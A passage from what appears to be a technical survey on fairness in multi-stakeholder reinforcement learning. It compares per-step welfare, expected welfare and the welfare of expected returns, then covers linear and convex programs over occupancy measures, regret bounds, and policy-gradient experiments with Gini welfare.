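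This takes polynomial time if the discount factors are reasonably far apart. When two of them are extremely close, the less patient stakeholder's interests can still matter for exponentially many steps. In tests with two stakeholders and 30 states, the running time fell from about 0.3 to about 0.01 seconds as the ratio between the discount factors rose from 1.32 to 16. With discount factors of 0.9 and 0.3, the running time grew linearly with the number of states, up to 2,000.

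These results are for the sum, which still depends on a common scale. An income of 3 a year forever is worth 9 to Alice and 4.5 to Bob, only because she is more patient. A designer who thinks a steady income should count equally for both can multiply each person's payoff by one minus their discount factor. With this change, the best time to expand the hotel is after three years instead of two.

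## Fairness on average or fairness in every run

So far, the welfare function W has ranked the repair crew's policies by their value vectors, which contain the expected number of repairs in each district. A designer can instead apply W to the result of each run, or to the rewards of each step, and then take the average. The order makes no difference if W is a weighted sum, but if W is non-linear, each procedure can select a different policy.

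### Three places to apply the welfare function

Let **r**₀, **r**₁, … be the reward vectors of a run, without discounting. There are three main criteria:

- Per-step welfare, E[W(**r**₀) + W(**r**₁) + …], applies W to each step's reward.
- Expected welfare, E[W(**r**₀ + **r**₁ + …)], applies W to each run's return vector.
- The welfare of expected returns, W(E[**r**₀ + **r**₁ + …]), applies W to the value vector.

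The multi-objective literature calls expected welfare ESR (expected scalarised returns) and the welfare of expected returns SER (scalarised expected returns).

Suppose an agent works for two people, A and B, for two days, and W is the minimum. The agent has three policies:

- Alternating gives (2, 0) on the first day and (0, 2) on the second.
- Sharing gives (0.8, 0.8) on both days.
- Under the coin flip, the agent tosses a coin at the start and works for the winner on both days. The winner gets 2.5 each day and the other person gets nothing.

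| | Return vector | Per-step welfare | Expected welfare | Welfare of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternating | (2, 2) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Sharing | (1.6, 1.6) | 1.6 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Coin flip | (5, 0) or (0, 5) | 0 | 0 | 2.5 |

A different policy is best under each criterion. Sharing has the highest per-step welfare, because the other two policies leave someone with nothing each day. Alternating has the highest expected welfare, since B's second day makes up for the first. The coin flip has the highest welfare of expected returns, because it gives each person an even chance of 5.

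Hall and colleagues add a fourth criterion, which applies W to the expected reward of each step and adds up the results. It gives the coin flip a value of 2.5 but gives alternating a value of 0, because it averages rewards over chance outcomes, but not over steps, before applying W.

Per-step welfare suits urgent needs. Hall and colleagues suggest that people may find it fairer and easier to understand, for example when a household has no electricity and the neighbours' lights are on. But it can be wasteful when people can wait. Here, each person gets 1.6 from sharing but would get 2 by taking turns.

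### Jensen's inequality

A function is concave if its value at the average of two vectors is at least the average of its values at those vectors. The p-means with p up to 1, including the minimum and the geometric mean, are concave, and so is generalised Gini welfare. For any concave W, Fan and colleagues note that Jensen's inequality gives

E[W(**G**)] ≤ W(E[**G**])

where **G** is the return vector of a run. Expected welfare therefore never exceeds the welfare of expected returns.

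To see why, let **m** = E[**G**]. Because W is concave, some linear function equals W at **m** and is nowhere below it:

W(**g**) ≤ W(**m**) + c₁(g₁ − m₁) + … + cₙ(gₙ − mₙ)

If we replace **g** with the random return vector **G** and take expectations, all the terms after W(**m**) become zero because E[Gᵢ] = mᵢ. The result is Jensen's inequality.

For the p-means and Gini welfare, per-step welfare is never higher than expected welfare either. Doubling all utilities doubles these functions, so

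W(**r**₀ + **r**₁) = 2 W( (**r**₀ + **r**₁)/2 ) ≥ W(**r**₀) + W(**r**₁)

Expected welfare and the welfare of expected returns are equal when every run has the same return vector, as under alternating. When welfare is the minimum return, they are also equal if the same person is worst-off, or tied for worst-off, in every run. For example, a coin toss between (1, 1) and (9, 9) scores 5 under both criteria. Expected minimum welfare therefore penalises randomness only when it changes who is worst-off.

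Expected welfare also depends on how the designer writes W. The product, the geometric mean and the sum of the logarithms give the same ranking of positive vectors, but their expectations can rank policies differently. Compare the toss between (1, 1) and (9, 9) with a certain (4, 4):

| | Certain (4, 4) | Toss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected product | 16 | 41 |
| Expected geometric mean | 4 | 5 |
| Expected sum of logarithms | 2.77 | 2.20 |

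Only the logarithms favour the certain result. Under the welfare of expected returns, all three functions favour the toss, because its value vector is (5, 5). (The product is not concave, so Jensen's inequality does not apply to it. The toss has an expected product of 41, but the product of its expected returns is only 25.)

The repair crew's value vectors alone don't determine expected welfare. Policy π₂, whose value vector is (12, 8, 6), might produce exactly those numbers every month, or it might produce (12, 16, 0) in half the months and (12, 0, 12) in the other half. The expected minimum is 6 in the steady version and 0 in the erratic one. If π₁ produces (24, 4, 2) every month, its expected minimum is 2, which is higher than the erratic π₂'s.

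### The dispute over unfair runs

Fan and colleagues choose expected welfare because they do not want to call a policy fair if it is unfair in every run and fair only on average. In their example, one policy produces returns of (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability, and another always gives each person slightly less than ½. The random policy has a slightly higher geometric mean of expected returns, but the geometric mean of the returns in each of its runs is 0, so expected welfare selects the other policy.

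The choice is easy in this example because the reliable policy sacrifices almost no expected return. But expected Nash welfare would still rank the reliable policy above the random one if the reliable policy gave each person only 0.01, one fiftieth of what they could expect from the toss. In the two-day example, expected welfare selects alternating over the coin flip, even though the coin flip's value vector of (2.5, 2.5) Pareto-dominates alternating's (2, 2).

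Some of the resistance to the coin flip may come from caution about risk rather than concern for fairness. If A and B both prefer a guaranteed 2 to an even chance of 5, the returns do not measure their utility correctly. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their total. Alternating then gives each an expected utility of 1.41, compared with 1.12 for the coin flip, so alternating also maximizes the welfare of expected utilities.

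*Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* takes the opposite position to Fan and colleagues. It argues that expected welfare cannot guarantee fairness because W is non-linear, and that a designer must optimise the welfare of expected returns. Non-linearity explains why the two criteria differ, but not which is fair. Optimising the welfare of expected returns also fails to guarantee fair treatment in any particular run, since it selects a coin flip that leaves someone with nothing every time.

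A better argument for this position comes from comparing two policies. One always gives (1, 3), and the other gives (0.9, 4) or (4, 0.9) with equal probability. If welfare is the minimum, expected welfare is 1 for the first policy and 0.9 for the second, so maximizing it selects the first, under which A always gets less than B. The random policy gives each person 2.45 on average and lowers the worst result by only 0.1.

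The paper also argues that the best action depends on the rewards collected so far. This is true when maximizing expected welfare, but Hall and colleagues point out that when maximizing the welfare of expected returns, a policy needs only the current state and time as inputs.

*Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that stochastic policies can improve fairness, but whether they can depends on the criterion. Working only for A gives (5, 0) and working only for B gives (0, 5), so each policy has a minimum of 0. Choosing between them with equal probability raises the minimum of expected returns to 2.5. Randomising cannot raise expected welfare above that of the best policy, because the expected welfare of a random choice between policies is a weighted average of their expected welfares.

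### Diamond's objection

Economists distinguish between ex-ante fairness, which concerns people's prospects before the random outcome is known, and ex-post fairness, which concerns what they get. In *Process fairness, outcome fairness, and dynamic consistency*, Trautmann and van de Kuilen call these process fairness and outcome fairness. The welfare of expected returns is an ex-ante criterion, and expected welfare is an ex-post criterion.

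The economist Peter Diamond made a well-known case for ex-ante fairness in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (1967), his reply to Harsanyi's argument for the sum. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) restates his example as a choice between using one policy for certain and holding a lottery between that policy and another, each with probability ½. Suppose the first policy gives A 1 and B 0, and the second gives A 0 and B 1. The sum is 1 under either policy, so a utilitarian who weights both people equally is indifferent between the certain policy and the lottery. Diamond thought the lottery was fairer because it gives B a chance.

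The objection still applies if the designer replaces the sum with another symmetric function but keeps using expected welfare. Symmetry gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, so any lottery between them has that score too. If the designer uses the welfare of expected returns instead, an even lottery has expected returns of (½, ½), which every W that meets the transfer principle ranks above (1, 0).

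Defenders of ex-post fairness can reply with another example. Suppose a third option gives both people 1 or both people 0, with equal probability:

| | Possible results | Expected minimum | Minimum of expected returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A for certain | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Toss for one winner | (1, 0) or (0, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| Shared luck | (1, 1) or (0, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The welfare of expected returns does not distinguish between shared luck and a toss that always leaves one person worse off than the other. Someone who thinks that the toss is better than giving everything to A, and that shared luck is better still, cannot rely on either criterion alone. *On the fair division of a random object* (2019) cites work by Broome, Ben-Porath and colleagues, and others on welfare functions that account for both kinds of fairness.

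A simple way to combine the minimum of expected returns with the expected minimum is to weight the first by λ and the second by 1 − λ. The three options then score 0, λ/2 and ½, which is the desired order for any λ strictly between 0 and 1. In the two-day example, the coin flip scores 2.5λ and alternating scores 2, so the coin flip scores higher only if λ is above 0.8. The designer still has to choose λ by deciding how much equal chances are worth compared with equal results.

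Harsanyi's theorem, which *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) applies to objectives in reinforcement learning, shows why a non-linear W cannot both respect unanimous preferences and satisfy the independence axiom of expected utility theory. This axiom implies that a lottery between two equally good results is as good as either one. Expected welfare ranks lotteries by an expectation, so it satisfies the axiom, but it can reject a policy that everyone prefers. The welfare of expected returns respects unanimous preferences if W is monotonic, but it violates the axiom.

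Harsanyi defended the independence axiom in 1975 by arguing that people who act for society should follow "higher standards of rationality" than in their private affairs. Amartya Sen replied in 1976 that he did not believe higher standards meant accepting the axiom. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023), which recounts this exchange, adds that Harsanyi's assumptions require society to have the same attitude to risk as its members. A planner could therefore not be more cautious with people's lives than those people would be themselves, which is in tension with Harsanyi's appeal to higher standards.

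### Tossing the coin again

Ex-ante fairness can also lead planners to abandon their own plans. In an example by the economist Mark Machina, a mother has one sweet and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She thinks a coin toss is fairer than simply giving the sweet to either child. Suppose Abigail wins. Handing over the sweet now gives returns of (1, 0), whereas another toss gives expected returns of (½, ½). If the mother applies the same criterion after every toss, she will keep tossing and never give the sweet to anyone.

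This problem is called time inconsistency (or dynamic inconsistency) because the plan that is best at the start is no longer best later. It can also remove the advantage of the coin flip in the two-day example. Suppose A wins the toss and receives 2.5 on the first day. If the agent can switch to B at short notice and provide 1.5 on the second day, switching raises the minimum return from 0 to 1.5, so an agent that reconsiders will switch. Each person's expected return before the toss then falls from 2.5 to (2.5 + 1.5)/2 = 2, which is no better than alternating.

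An agent that maximizes expected welfare avoids this inconsistency if it counts the rewards collected so far. A plan's expected welfare is an average over the first day's possible outcomes, so the agent can choose the best continuation for each outcome. It then has no reason to change those choices after seeing what happens on the first day.

Trautmann and Wakker (2010) defend ex-ante fairness with Machina's idea of resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because it was the best one when it was chosen. The mother can give Abigail the sweet because Benjamin had an equal chance, and she doesn't need a device to stop her from changing her mind. Bradley and Stefansson (2025), in *Fairness, ambiguity and dynamic consistency*, consider the hypothesis that people prefer fairness because they value chances for their own sake, not only for what they lead to. On this view, the mother has a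 reason to treat Benjamin's lost chance differently from never having had one.

An agent that follows a fixed policy for the whole run cannot toss the coin again. Replanning during the run creates the risk, which can affect deterministic plans too. Hall and colleagues simulate a power grid with a controller that plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first step and then plans again. The plan that minimises the largest total cost gives one household no energy from the grid at first and compensates it later. If the controller keeps replanning, the household may never be compensated.

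In another test on the same grid, Hall and colleagues reduced the capacity of one power line. The initial plan, which minimised the largest cost, spread the burden across all consumers. But after repeated replanning, the consumer with the largest load behind that line was even worse off than under a controller that minimised total cost, and total cost was 13 per cent higher.

### One run or many

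Kim and colleagues recommend expected welfare when the result of a single run matters most, and the welfare of expected returns when the policy runs many times and rewards accumulate. *On the fair division of a random object* similarly justifies fairness in expectation by treating its single allocation as a repeated decision.

The two-day coin flip shows how many runs this can take. Suppose the agent repeats it with the same two people, making a fresh toss each time. The table shows the lower of their two totals, averaged over the possible tosses and divided by the number of runs:

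| Number of runs | 1 | 2 | 10 | 16 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0 | 1.25 | 1.88 | 2.01 | 2.30 |
| Alternating | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The coin flip overtakes alternating at 16 runs, and its score approaches 2.5 as the number of runs grows. An agent that can remember earlier runs can instead work only for A in one run and only for B in the next. Each person then averages exactly 2.5 per run over every two runs, provided that switching between runs carries no penalty. Fan and colleagues give the example of an assistant that buys desserts for a household and should remember whose favourite it bought in previous weeks. An agent has a reason to take turns like this if it treats a series of runs as one long run and maximises expected welfare over the whole series.

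Repetition also helps only if the same people benefit from later runs. In the taxi experiment by Fan and colleagues, each reward entry belongs to a route rather than a passenger, so better service tomorrow does not compensate a passenger who waited in vain today.

Even when many runs affect the same person, averaging over them is not always justified, because a good run may not make up for a bad one. Hayes and colleagues describe a commuter who travels to work every day. If the employer is flexible, early arrivals can make up for late ones, so the welfare of expected returns is the right criterion. If the employer fines every late arrival, the result of each journey matters, so expected welfare is the right criterion.

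Hall and colleagues compare the criteria in a simulation of a bus company that serves a city and a suburb. The company has 13 buses, including four spares, and decides each day for a week where to send the spares. Demand in the suburb is constant, while demand in the city switches at random between moderate and high. Each area's utility is the total waiting time that the spare buses save, and W is the smaller of the two utilities.

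Under per-step welfare, the two areas gained equally each day, but their weekly totals were Pareto-dominated by those under the other criteria. Under the welfare of expected returns, the company sent more spares to the city on busy days and compensated the suburb on moderate days. The areas' totals were therefore nearly equal in a typical week, when demand was high on about a quarter of the days, but far apart in a week when it was high every day. Under expected welfare, the company kept track of which area had fallen behind and compensated it, so the final gap was much smaller in both kinds of week.

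## Computing a policy for the welfare of expected returns

Once the designer has chosen W and decided to apply it to expected returns, they must still find the policy π with the highest W(V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π)). The repair crew chooses between three policies, but a process with only 20 states and four actions has about a trillion deterministic stationary policies and infinitely many stochastic ones. Planning algorithms normally use the Bellman equation to avoid searching through them all, but this equation doesn't work directly when W is non-linear.

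### Why the Bellman equation fails

As with the machine's output and cost, a weighted sum turns the problem into an ordinary MDP with a single reward, c₁R₁ + … + cₙRₙ. Standard algorithms therefore apply, and some deterministic policy is optimal. But the weights give little control over how balanced the result is. In *On Finding Compromise Solutions in Multiobjective Markov Decision Processes*, Perny and Weng generated 100 random problems in which a robot moves around a grid and collects two conflicting rewards. The weighted sum led to a poor compromise in most of them.

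With a non-linear W, the best choice at a later step can depend on earlier rewards. Suppose an agent works for two people over two steps. The first step gives them (6, 0) whatever the agent does, and the second offers a choice:

| Choice at step two | Step two alone | Both steps |
|---|---|---|
| 6 for the second person | (0, 6) | (6, 6) |
| 3 for each person | (3, 3) | (9, 3) |

Algorithms based on the Bellman equation work backwards from the last step. For that step alone, every W that meets the transfer principle ranks (3, 3) above (0, 6). Over both steps, the same W ranks (6, 6) above (9, 3), so working backwards leads to the wrong choice.

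Keeping a record of past rewards solves only part of the problem. Suppose a coin toss takes the agent to one of two states. In one it can choose (4, 0) or (1, 1), and in the other (0, 4) or (1, 1). Within each state, (1, 1) has the higher minimum, but choosing (4, 0) in one and (0, 4) in the other produces the value vector (2, 2), whose minimum is higher still. The best action in one state therefore depends on what the agent would do in the other, even though each run reaches only one of them. Hall and colleagues note that per-step welfare avoids both difficulties, because W turns each step's reward vector into a fixed number and the result is an ordinary MDP.

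Whether rewards are discounted or averaged over time also matters. *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning with Average and Discounted Rewards* (Siddique, Weng and Zimmer, 2020) shows that under discounting, the policy with the highest Gini welfare can depend on the starting state. If the agent instead maximises the Gini welfare of long-run average rewards, a single policy is optimal from every starting state, provided the agent can travel between the states that matter in the long run. The paper also proves that a policy optimised for discounted rewards comes arbitrarily close to this optimum as γ approaches 1.

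### Programs over occupancy measures

If the transition function is known, the planner can search over occupancy measures instead of policies. For a run of H steps, let q_h(s, a) be the probability that the agent is in state s and takes action a at step h. These probabilities must satisfy the flow constraints:

- Σₐ q₁(s, a) = μ(s) for every state s;
- Σₐ q_(h+1)(s, a) = Σ q_h(s′, a′) T(s′, a′, s) for every state s and every step h before the last, where the second sum runs over all s′ and a′;
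- q_h(s, a) ≥ 0.

Stakeholder i's utility is V_i(q) = Σ q_h(s, a) R_i(s, a), summed over all steps, states and actions. The planner maximises W(V₁(q), …, Vₙ(q)) subject to the flow constraints. When W is concave, this is a convex program, so any local optimum is also a global optimum. Dividing each q_h(s, a) by its sum over actions at that state and step gives the policy.

This search also covers policies with memory. Any policy that uses the whole history has the same occupancy measure, and therefore the same welfare, as some policy that uses only the state and the step. Siddique and colleagues prove that a stationary stochastic policy is enough when rewards are discounted over an infinite horizon. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* argues that remembering past rewards can make a policy fairer, but for the welfare of expected returns, memory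 helps only if the designer rules out stochastic policies.

Mandal and Gan write out a program for each of the main welfare functions. The one for the minimum has an extra variable t:

maximise t, subject to V_i(q) ≥ t for every stakeholder i and the flow constraints

Everything in it is linear, so any linear-programming solver can handle it. At the optimum, t is the utility of the worst-off stakeholder.

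Perny and Weng used a similar linear program in 2010. It divides each objective's shortfall from its best value by an estimate of that objective's range, then minimises the largest of these scaled shortfalls. A small extra term for the total shortfall ensures that no other policy dominates the result. Dividing by ranges has the drawback described earlier, that adding a useless option can change which policy is chosen.

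Generalised Gini welfare looks harder because the planner does not know in advance who will be worst off. But as in the game behind the veil of ignorance, Gini welfare is the smallest total that any assignment of the weights to stakeholders can give, so the program is

maximise t, subject to w₁V_σ(1)(q) + … + wₙV_σ(n)(q) ≥ t for every ordering σ of the stakeholders and the flow constraints

Three stakeholders have six orderings, but ten have 3,628,800. Mandal and Gan avoid listing them by using the ellipsoid method, which needs only a way to find a violated constraint. For a proposed q and t, it is enough to check the ordering from the lowest utility to the highest. (Their appendix prints the reverse order, which would check the least demanding constraint. For π₂ and weights of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), it would accept any t up to 9.67, although the Gini welfare is 7.67.)

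A smaller linear program does without the orderings altogether. Let S_k be the combined utility of the k worst-off stakeholders. Gini welfare equals

(w₁ − w₂)S₁ + (w₂ − w₃)S₂ + … + wₙSₙ

and S_k is the largest possible value of k·r_k − Σᵢ d_ik, where d_ik ≥ r_k − V_i(q) and d_ik ≥ 0. To see why, set r_k to the kth lowest utility. Each d_ik is then the amount by which stakeholder i falls short of it, and subtracting the shortfalls from k·r_k leaves the sum of the k lowest utilities. Treating every r_k and d_ik as a variable adds n + n² variables, or 110 for ten stakeholders. Under π₂, the three sums are 6, 14 and 26, so the weights (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) give (6 + 14 + 26)/6 = 7.67, as before.

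For Nash welfare, the program is

maximise log V₁(q) + … + log Vₙ(q), subject to the flow constraints

The logarithm of a linear function is concave, so this program is convex but not linear. Hall and colleagues use the geometric mean instead, which also makes the program convex.

### Why the best policy may be random

Suppose an agent makes a single decision for two people and has three actions, worth (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) to them. The occupancy measure gives the probabilities of the actions, p₁, p₂ and p₃, and the two people's utilities are 10p₁ + 4p₃ and 10p₂ + 4p₃.

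| Policy | Value vector | Minimum | Product | Gini, weights (2/3, 1/3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | (10, 0) | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Second action | (0, 10) | 0 | 0 | 3.33 |
| Third action | (4, 4) | 4 | 16 | 4 |
| Coin toss between the first two | (5, 5) | 5 | 25 | 5 |

The two utilities never add up to more than 10, so no policy can give both people more than 5. All three programs therefore set p₁ = p₂ = ½, which leaves out the third action, the only one that gives both people the same utility. A weighted sum does not single out this coin toss, because with unequal weights one of the first two actions maximises it, and with equal weights those two actions and every mixture of them score the same.

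Perny and Weng tested this in a second experiment. For each action in the starting state, they picked one of the two rewards at random and added 5 to it, which made every deterministic policy unbalanced. Their linear program still found balanced solutions, which had to be random policies.

If the agent has to choose between the three actions 100 times in a run, the result depends on how it randomises. Tossing a coin once at the start gives one person 1,000 and the other 0. Tossing it again for each decision gives each person 500 on average, with a standard deviation of 50. Both methods have the same occupancy measure, so they are the same solution to the programs, but the policy that the planner reads off uses a new toss for each decision.

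Only a little randomness is necessary. A linear program that has an optimum has one at a corner of the feasible set, where there are at most as many non-zero variables as constraints (not counting non-negativity constraints). In the program for the minimum, such a corner gives one action for each state and step that the agent can reach, plus at most n − 1 further actions in the whole run. With three districts, the crew would have to randomise at no more than two points.

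No mixture of the crew's three policies has higher Nash welfare than π₂, as the earlier comparison of ratios showed. For instance, replacing a tenth of π₂ with π₁ gives (13.2, 7.6, 5.6) and lowers the product from 576 to 562. A mixture can be better under other welfare functions. At p = ½, π₂ has the highest p-mean of the three policies, 8.49, but a mixture of one sixth π₁ and five sixths π₂ gives (14, 7.33, 5.33), which has a p-mean of 8.52.

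### Learning when the transitions are unknown

The programs require the transition probabilities T(s, a, s′). Mandal and Gan consider an agent that knows the rewards, which lie between 0 and 1, but has to learn the transitions over K runs. Their algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the runs so far.
2. Form a set of plausible models around the estimate. The set is wide for actions that the agent has rarely tried and narrows as it tries them more often.
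3. Find the model in the set and the policy that together give the highest W.
4. Follow that policy for one run and record the transitions.

This approach is called optimistic planning. The set contains the true model with high probability, and when it does, the predicted welfare is at least as high as the best policy's true welfare. If the prediction is accurate, the agent's policy is as good as the best one. If the prediction is too high, the policy must have led the agent to take actions whose effects it did not know well, so the run improves its estimate of those effects.

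Regret measures the cost of learning. It is the welfare of the best policy minus the welfare of the policy that the agent used, added up over all K runs. With S states and A actions, Mandal and Gan's bounds are as follows, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| | Regret is at most | In the worst case, regret is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | H²S√(AK) | √(HSAK) |
| Generalised Gini | H²S√(AK) | √(HSAK) |
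| Nash welfare | nHⁿ⁺¹S√(AK) | n(H/2)ⁿ√(SAK) |

Because the bounds grow with √K, the average regret per run shrinks towards zero, and quadrupling the number of runs halves the bound on this average. The number of stakeholders doesn't appear in the bounds for the minimum and Gini welfare, but the bounds for Nash welfare grow exponentially with it.

This growth largely reflects scale, because regret for Nash welfare is measured in units of the product. With 30 steps, the largest possible product is 27,000 for three stakeholders and about 590 trillion for ten. Dividing each upper bound by the largest possible welfare (Hⁿ for the product and H for the minimum) gives nHS√(AK) for the product and HS√(AK) for the minimum, which differ only by a factor of n.

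In Mandal and Gan's example for the lower bound, the stakeholders have no conflict, since each gets 1 per step in a good state and 0 in a bad one. The agent moves through a tree of choices. Almost every final choice leads to the good state with probability ½, but one has a slightly higher probability, ½ + Δ, and the agent has to find it. If Δ is 0.05, missing it lowers each stakeholder's expected utility by about 9 per cent. With ten stakeholders, this lowers the product of their expected utilities by about 61 per cent, but the geometric mean by only about 9 per cent.

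The third step of the algorithm is the hardest to compute because the agent chooses from infinitely many models. Mandal and Gan show that it takes polynomial time for the minimum and Nash welfare. For Gini welfare, the time grows exponentially with the number of stakeholders because their program has a constraint for every ordering of the stakeholders. The smaller Gini program above has only about n² such constraints, which suggests that the exponential growth is avoidable.

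For the minimum, they propose a second algorithm based on a game. One player chooses a policy that maximises a weighted sum of the rewards, and an opponent chooses the weights, giving more weight to whoever has received least. In the example with three actions, the first player would keep switching between (10, 0) and (0, 10) as the weights shifted, and each person would average about 5 per run. This algorithm has a regret bound of HS√(AK), which is better by a factor of H, but for a weaker definition of regret that compares each stakeholder's total over all runs. A run that gives (10, 0) does no harm under this definition if a later one gives (0, 10). The algorithm therefore suits an agent that serves the same people throughout.

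### A finite program for α-fairness

Ju, Ghosh and Shroff (2023), in *Achieving Fairness in Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes Using Reinforcement Learning*, also use optimism, but their agent has to learn the rewards as well. They maximise α-fairness, the sum of V_i^(1−α)/(1 − α), or of log V_i when α = 1. α-fairness ranks policies the same way as the p-mean with p = 1 − α, so α = 1 corresponds to Nash welfare, and the ranking approaches that of the minimum as α grows.

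Their planning step has a finite number of variables. W never falls when a reward rises, so the most optimistic reward is simply the estimate plus its margin of error. For the transitions, they let z_h(s, a, s′) be the probability of being in s at step h, taking action a and arriving in s′. If the estimated probability of arriving in s′ is p̄, with a margin of β, the constraint is

(p̄ − β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y) ≤ z_h(s, a, s′) ≤ (p̄ + β) Σ_y z_h(s, a, y)

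This is linear in z, so the agent can choose a model and a policy together by solving one convex program. Ju and colleagues consider this approach more efficient than Mandal and Gan's method, which starts from a program with infinitely many variables.

The main term of their regret bound is C·H²nS√(AK), where C depends on the welfare function. For the minimum, C is 1/n, so the bound matches Mandal and Gan's. For α-fairness, C is ε^(−α), where ε is the least that any stakeholder can receive in a run. The bound for Nash welfare is therefore H²nS√(AK)/ε, which is not exponential in n. As Ju and colleagues acknowledge, it cannot be compared directly with Mandal and Gan's bound, because it bounds regret in the sum of the logarithms rather than the product.

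Low utilities take the place of large products as the source of difficulty. Near zero, a small error in someone's estimated utility causes a large error in its logarithm. If ε is 0.1, C is 10 for α = 1 and 1,000 for α = 3. (Ju and colleagues write that C decreases as α increases, but this is true only when ε is above 1.)

They guarantee a positive ε by assuming that every stakeholder receives at least ε/H at every step. The repair crew example violates this assumption because at least two districts receive nothing at each step. Adding a small constant to every reward would satisfy the assumption but move the districts' zero points, which could change which policy has the highest Nash welfare.

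After K runs, the agent can stop learning and choose one of its K policies at random. The value vector of this mixture is the average of the policies' value vectors, so for a concave W its welfare is at least their average welfare. If the average regret is low, the mixture is therefore a good final policy. Ju and colleagues also give a version for an agent that has only a fixed set of past data. This version replaces optimism with pessimism by lowering each estimated reward according to how uncertain the data are. The policy it learns loses little welfare compared with the best policy if the data cover the states and actions that the best policy would use.

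### Policy gradients for large problems

All these programs have at least one variable for every state, action and step, which is impractical when the state is a camera image or the traffic at a junction. The alternative is a policy with adjustable parameters θ, usually the weights of a neural network, which the agent improves in small steps. By the chain rule,

∇W(V₁(θ), …, Vₙ(θ)) = Σᵢ (∂W/∂Vᵢ) · ∇Vᵢ(θ)

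where ∇ is the gradient with respect to θ. Ordinary reinforcement learning already provides an estimate of each ∇Vᵢ, based on the formula

∇Vᵢ(θ) = E[ Gᵢ · Σ_h ∇log π(a_h | s_h) ]

where Gᵢ is stakeholder i's return in a run. Each update is therefore an ordinary policy-gradient step for a weighted sum of the rewards, with weights ∂W/∂Vᵢ that the agent recalculates as the utilities change. For the crew, the weights on districts 1, 2 and 3 would be:

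| Welfare function | Weight on stakeholder i | At π₁ | At π₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Nash (sum of logarithms) | 1/Vᵢ | 0.04, 0.25, 0.50 | 0.08, 0.13, 0.17 |
| Gini, weights (1/2, 1/3, 1/6) | The weight of i's rank | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 | 1/6, 1/3, 1/2 |
| Minimum | 1 for the worst-off, 0 for others | 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1 |

Under Nash welfare, an extra repair in district 3 counts twelve times as much as one in district 1 at π₁, but only twice as much at π₂. Because the weights change with the policy, the agent can also learn the coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 10). If it chooses the first action more than half the time, the second person's weight rises and the next update moves the probability of that action back towards ½.

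The agent has to estimate Vᵢ to calculate the weights. For Nash welfare, Ju and colleagues estimate ∇Vᵢ/Vᵢ by averaging the numerator and the denominator separately over a batch of runs and then dividing. A ratio of averages is generally biased, though they call this one unbiased. Larger batches reduce the bias, but with a batch of one run, Gᵢ cancels out and leaves only the sum of ∇log π, whose expected value is zero, so the agent would learn nothing.

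Hall and colleagues apply the chain rule to systems that adjust their decisions in response to measured results. In their simulation, a server divides its transmitting power between three video streams with different reception. Maximising the sum of the frame rates starved the streams that used power less efficiently, while maximising the minimum pushed the frame rates towards equality, however much efficiency this lost. Maximising Nash welfare gave each stream equal power. Hall and colleagues note that these properties hold only once the system has settled, so one stream could still bear most of the burden of each adjustment.

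### Experiments with Gini welfare

Siddique and colleagues adapted three standard deep reinforcement learning algorithms to Gini welfare. The adapted versions of two policy-gradient methods, A2C and PPO, use the weights described above. The third algorithm, DQN, learns to predict the future reward of each action. The adapted DQN predicts a vector for each action, adds the latest reward and chooses the action with the highest Gini welfare. Siddique and colleagues point out that this maximises expected Gini welfare, which by Jensen's inequality is only a lower bound on the welfare of expected returns.

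They tested the algorithms in three simulations:

| Simulation | Stakeholders | Decision | Training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 2 species, sea otters and the abalone they eat | Which of five measures to take | 50 |
| Traffic lights | 4 directions at a junction | Which lanes get a green light | 50 |
| Data centre | 16 computers sharing a network | How much bandwidth each computer gets | 20 |

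Siddique and colleagues mainly compared the adapted algorithms with the originals, which maximise average utility. They left DQN out of the data-centre simulation because the actions there are continuous. In every simulation, each adapted algorithm achieved higher Gini welfare and a lower coefficient of variation, a measure of inequality, than its original. Average utility fell, but they describe the loss as limited. Raising the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.99999 in the traffic simulation made little difference, so discounting did not noticeably distort the long-run results there.

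The higher Gini scores mainly confirm that the algorithms optimise their intended objective. The lower inequality is more informative, though the comparison doesn't include any other method designed for fairness. The weights also matter because each is half the one before. In the data centre, the four worst-off computers therefore carry about 94 per cent of the total weight, and the best-off carries almost none.

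The evidence on whether randomisation helps is mixed. The adapted DQN, which learns a deterministic policy, did well in the conservation problem but worse than the policy-gradient methods at the junction. Siddique and colleagues suggest that the junction may require a stochastic policy, partly because the agent cannot observe everything. But DQN also differs from the other algorithms in other ways, so the result does not show that its lack of randomness was the cause.

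An agent trained in this way must be retrained from scratch if the designer changes the Gini weights. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, published in 2026, removes this need by giving the network the weights as an input and training it on many sets of weights. It extends the Envelope algorithm, which does the same for weighted sums, and reports fairer results than existing multi-objective methods in three domains.

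The paper also shows that a policy with the highest Gini welfare always maximises some weighted sum of the utilities. The coin toss worth (5, 5) does so only with equal weights, where it ties with (10, 0) and (0, 10), and an algorithm that breaks the tie by picking a single action ends up at one of those instead. One of the paper's three new algorithms learns stochastic policies, which can represent the coin toss. Guarantees like Mandal and Gan's are still missing for large problems, and Hall and colleagues list efficient and reliable learning algorithms for welfare functions among the open problems of 2026.

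## Computing a policy for expected welfare

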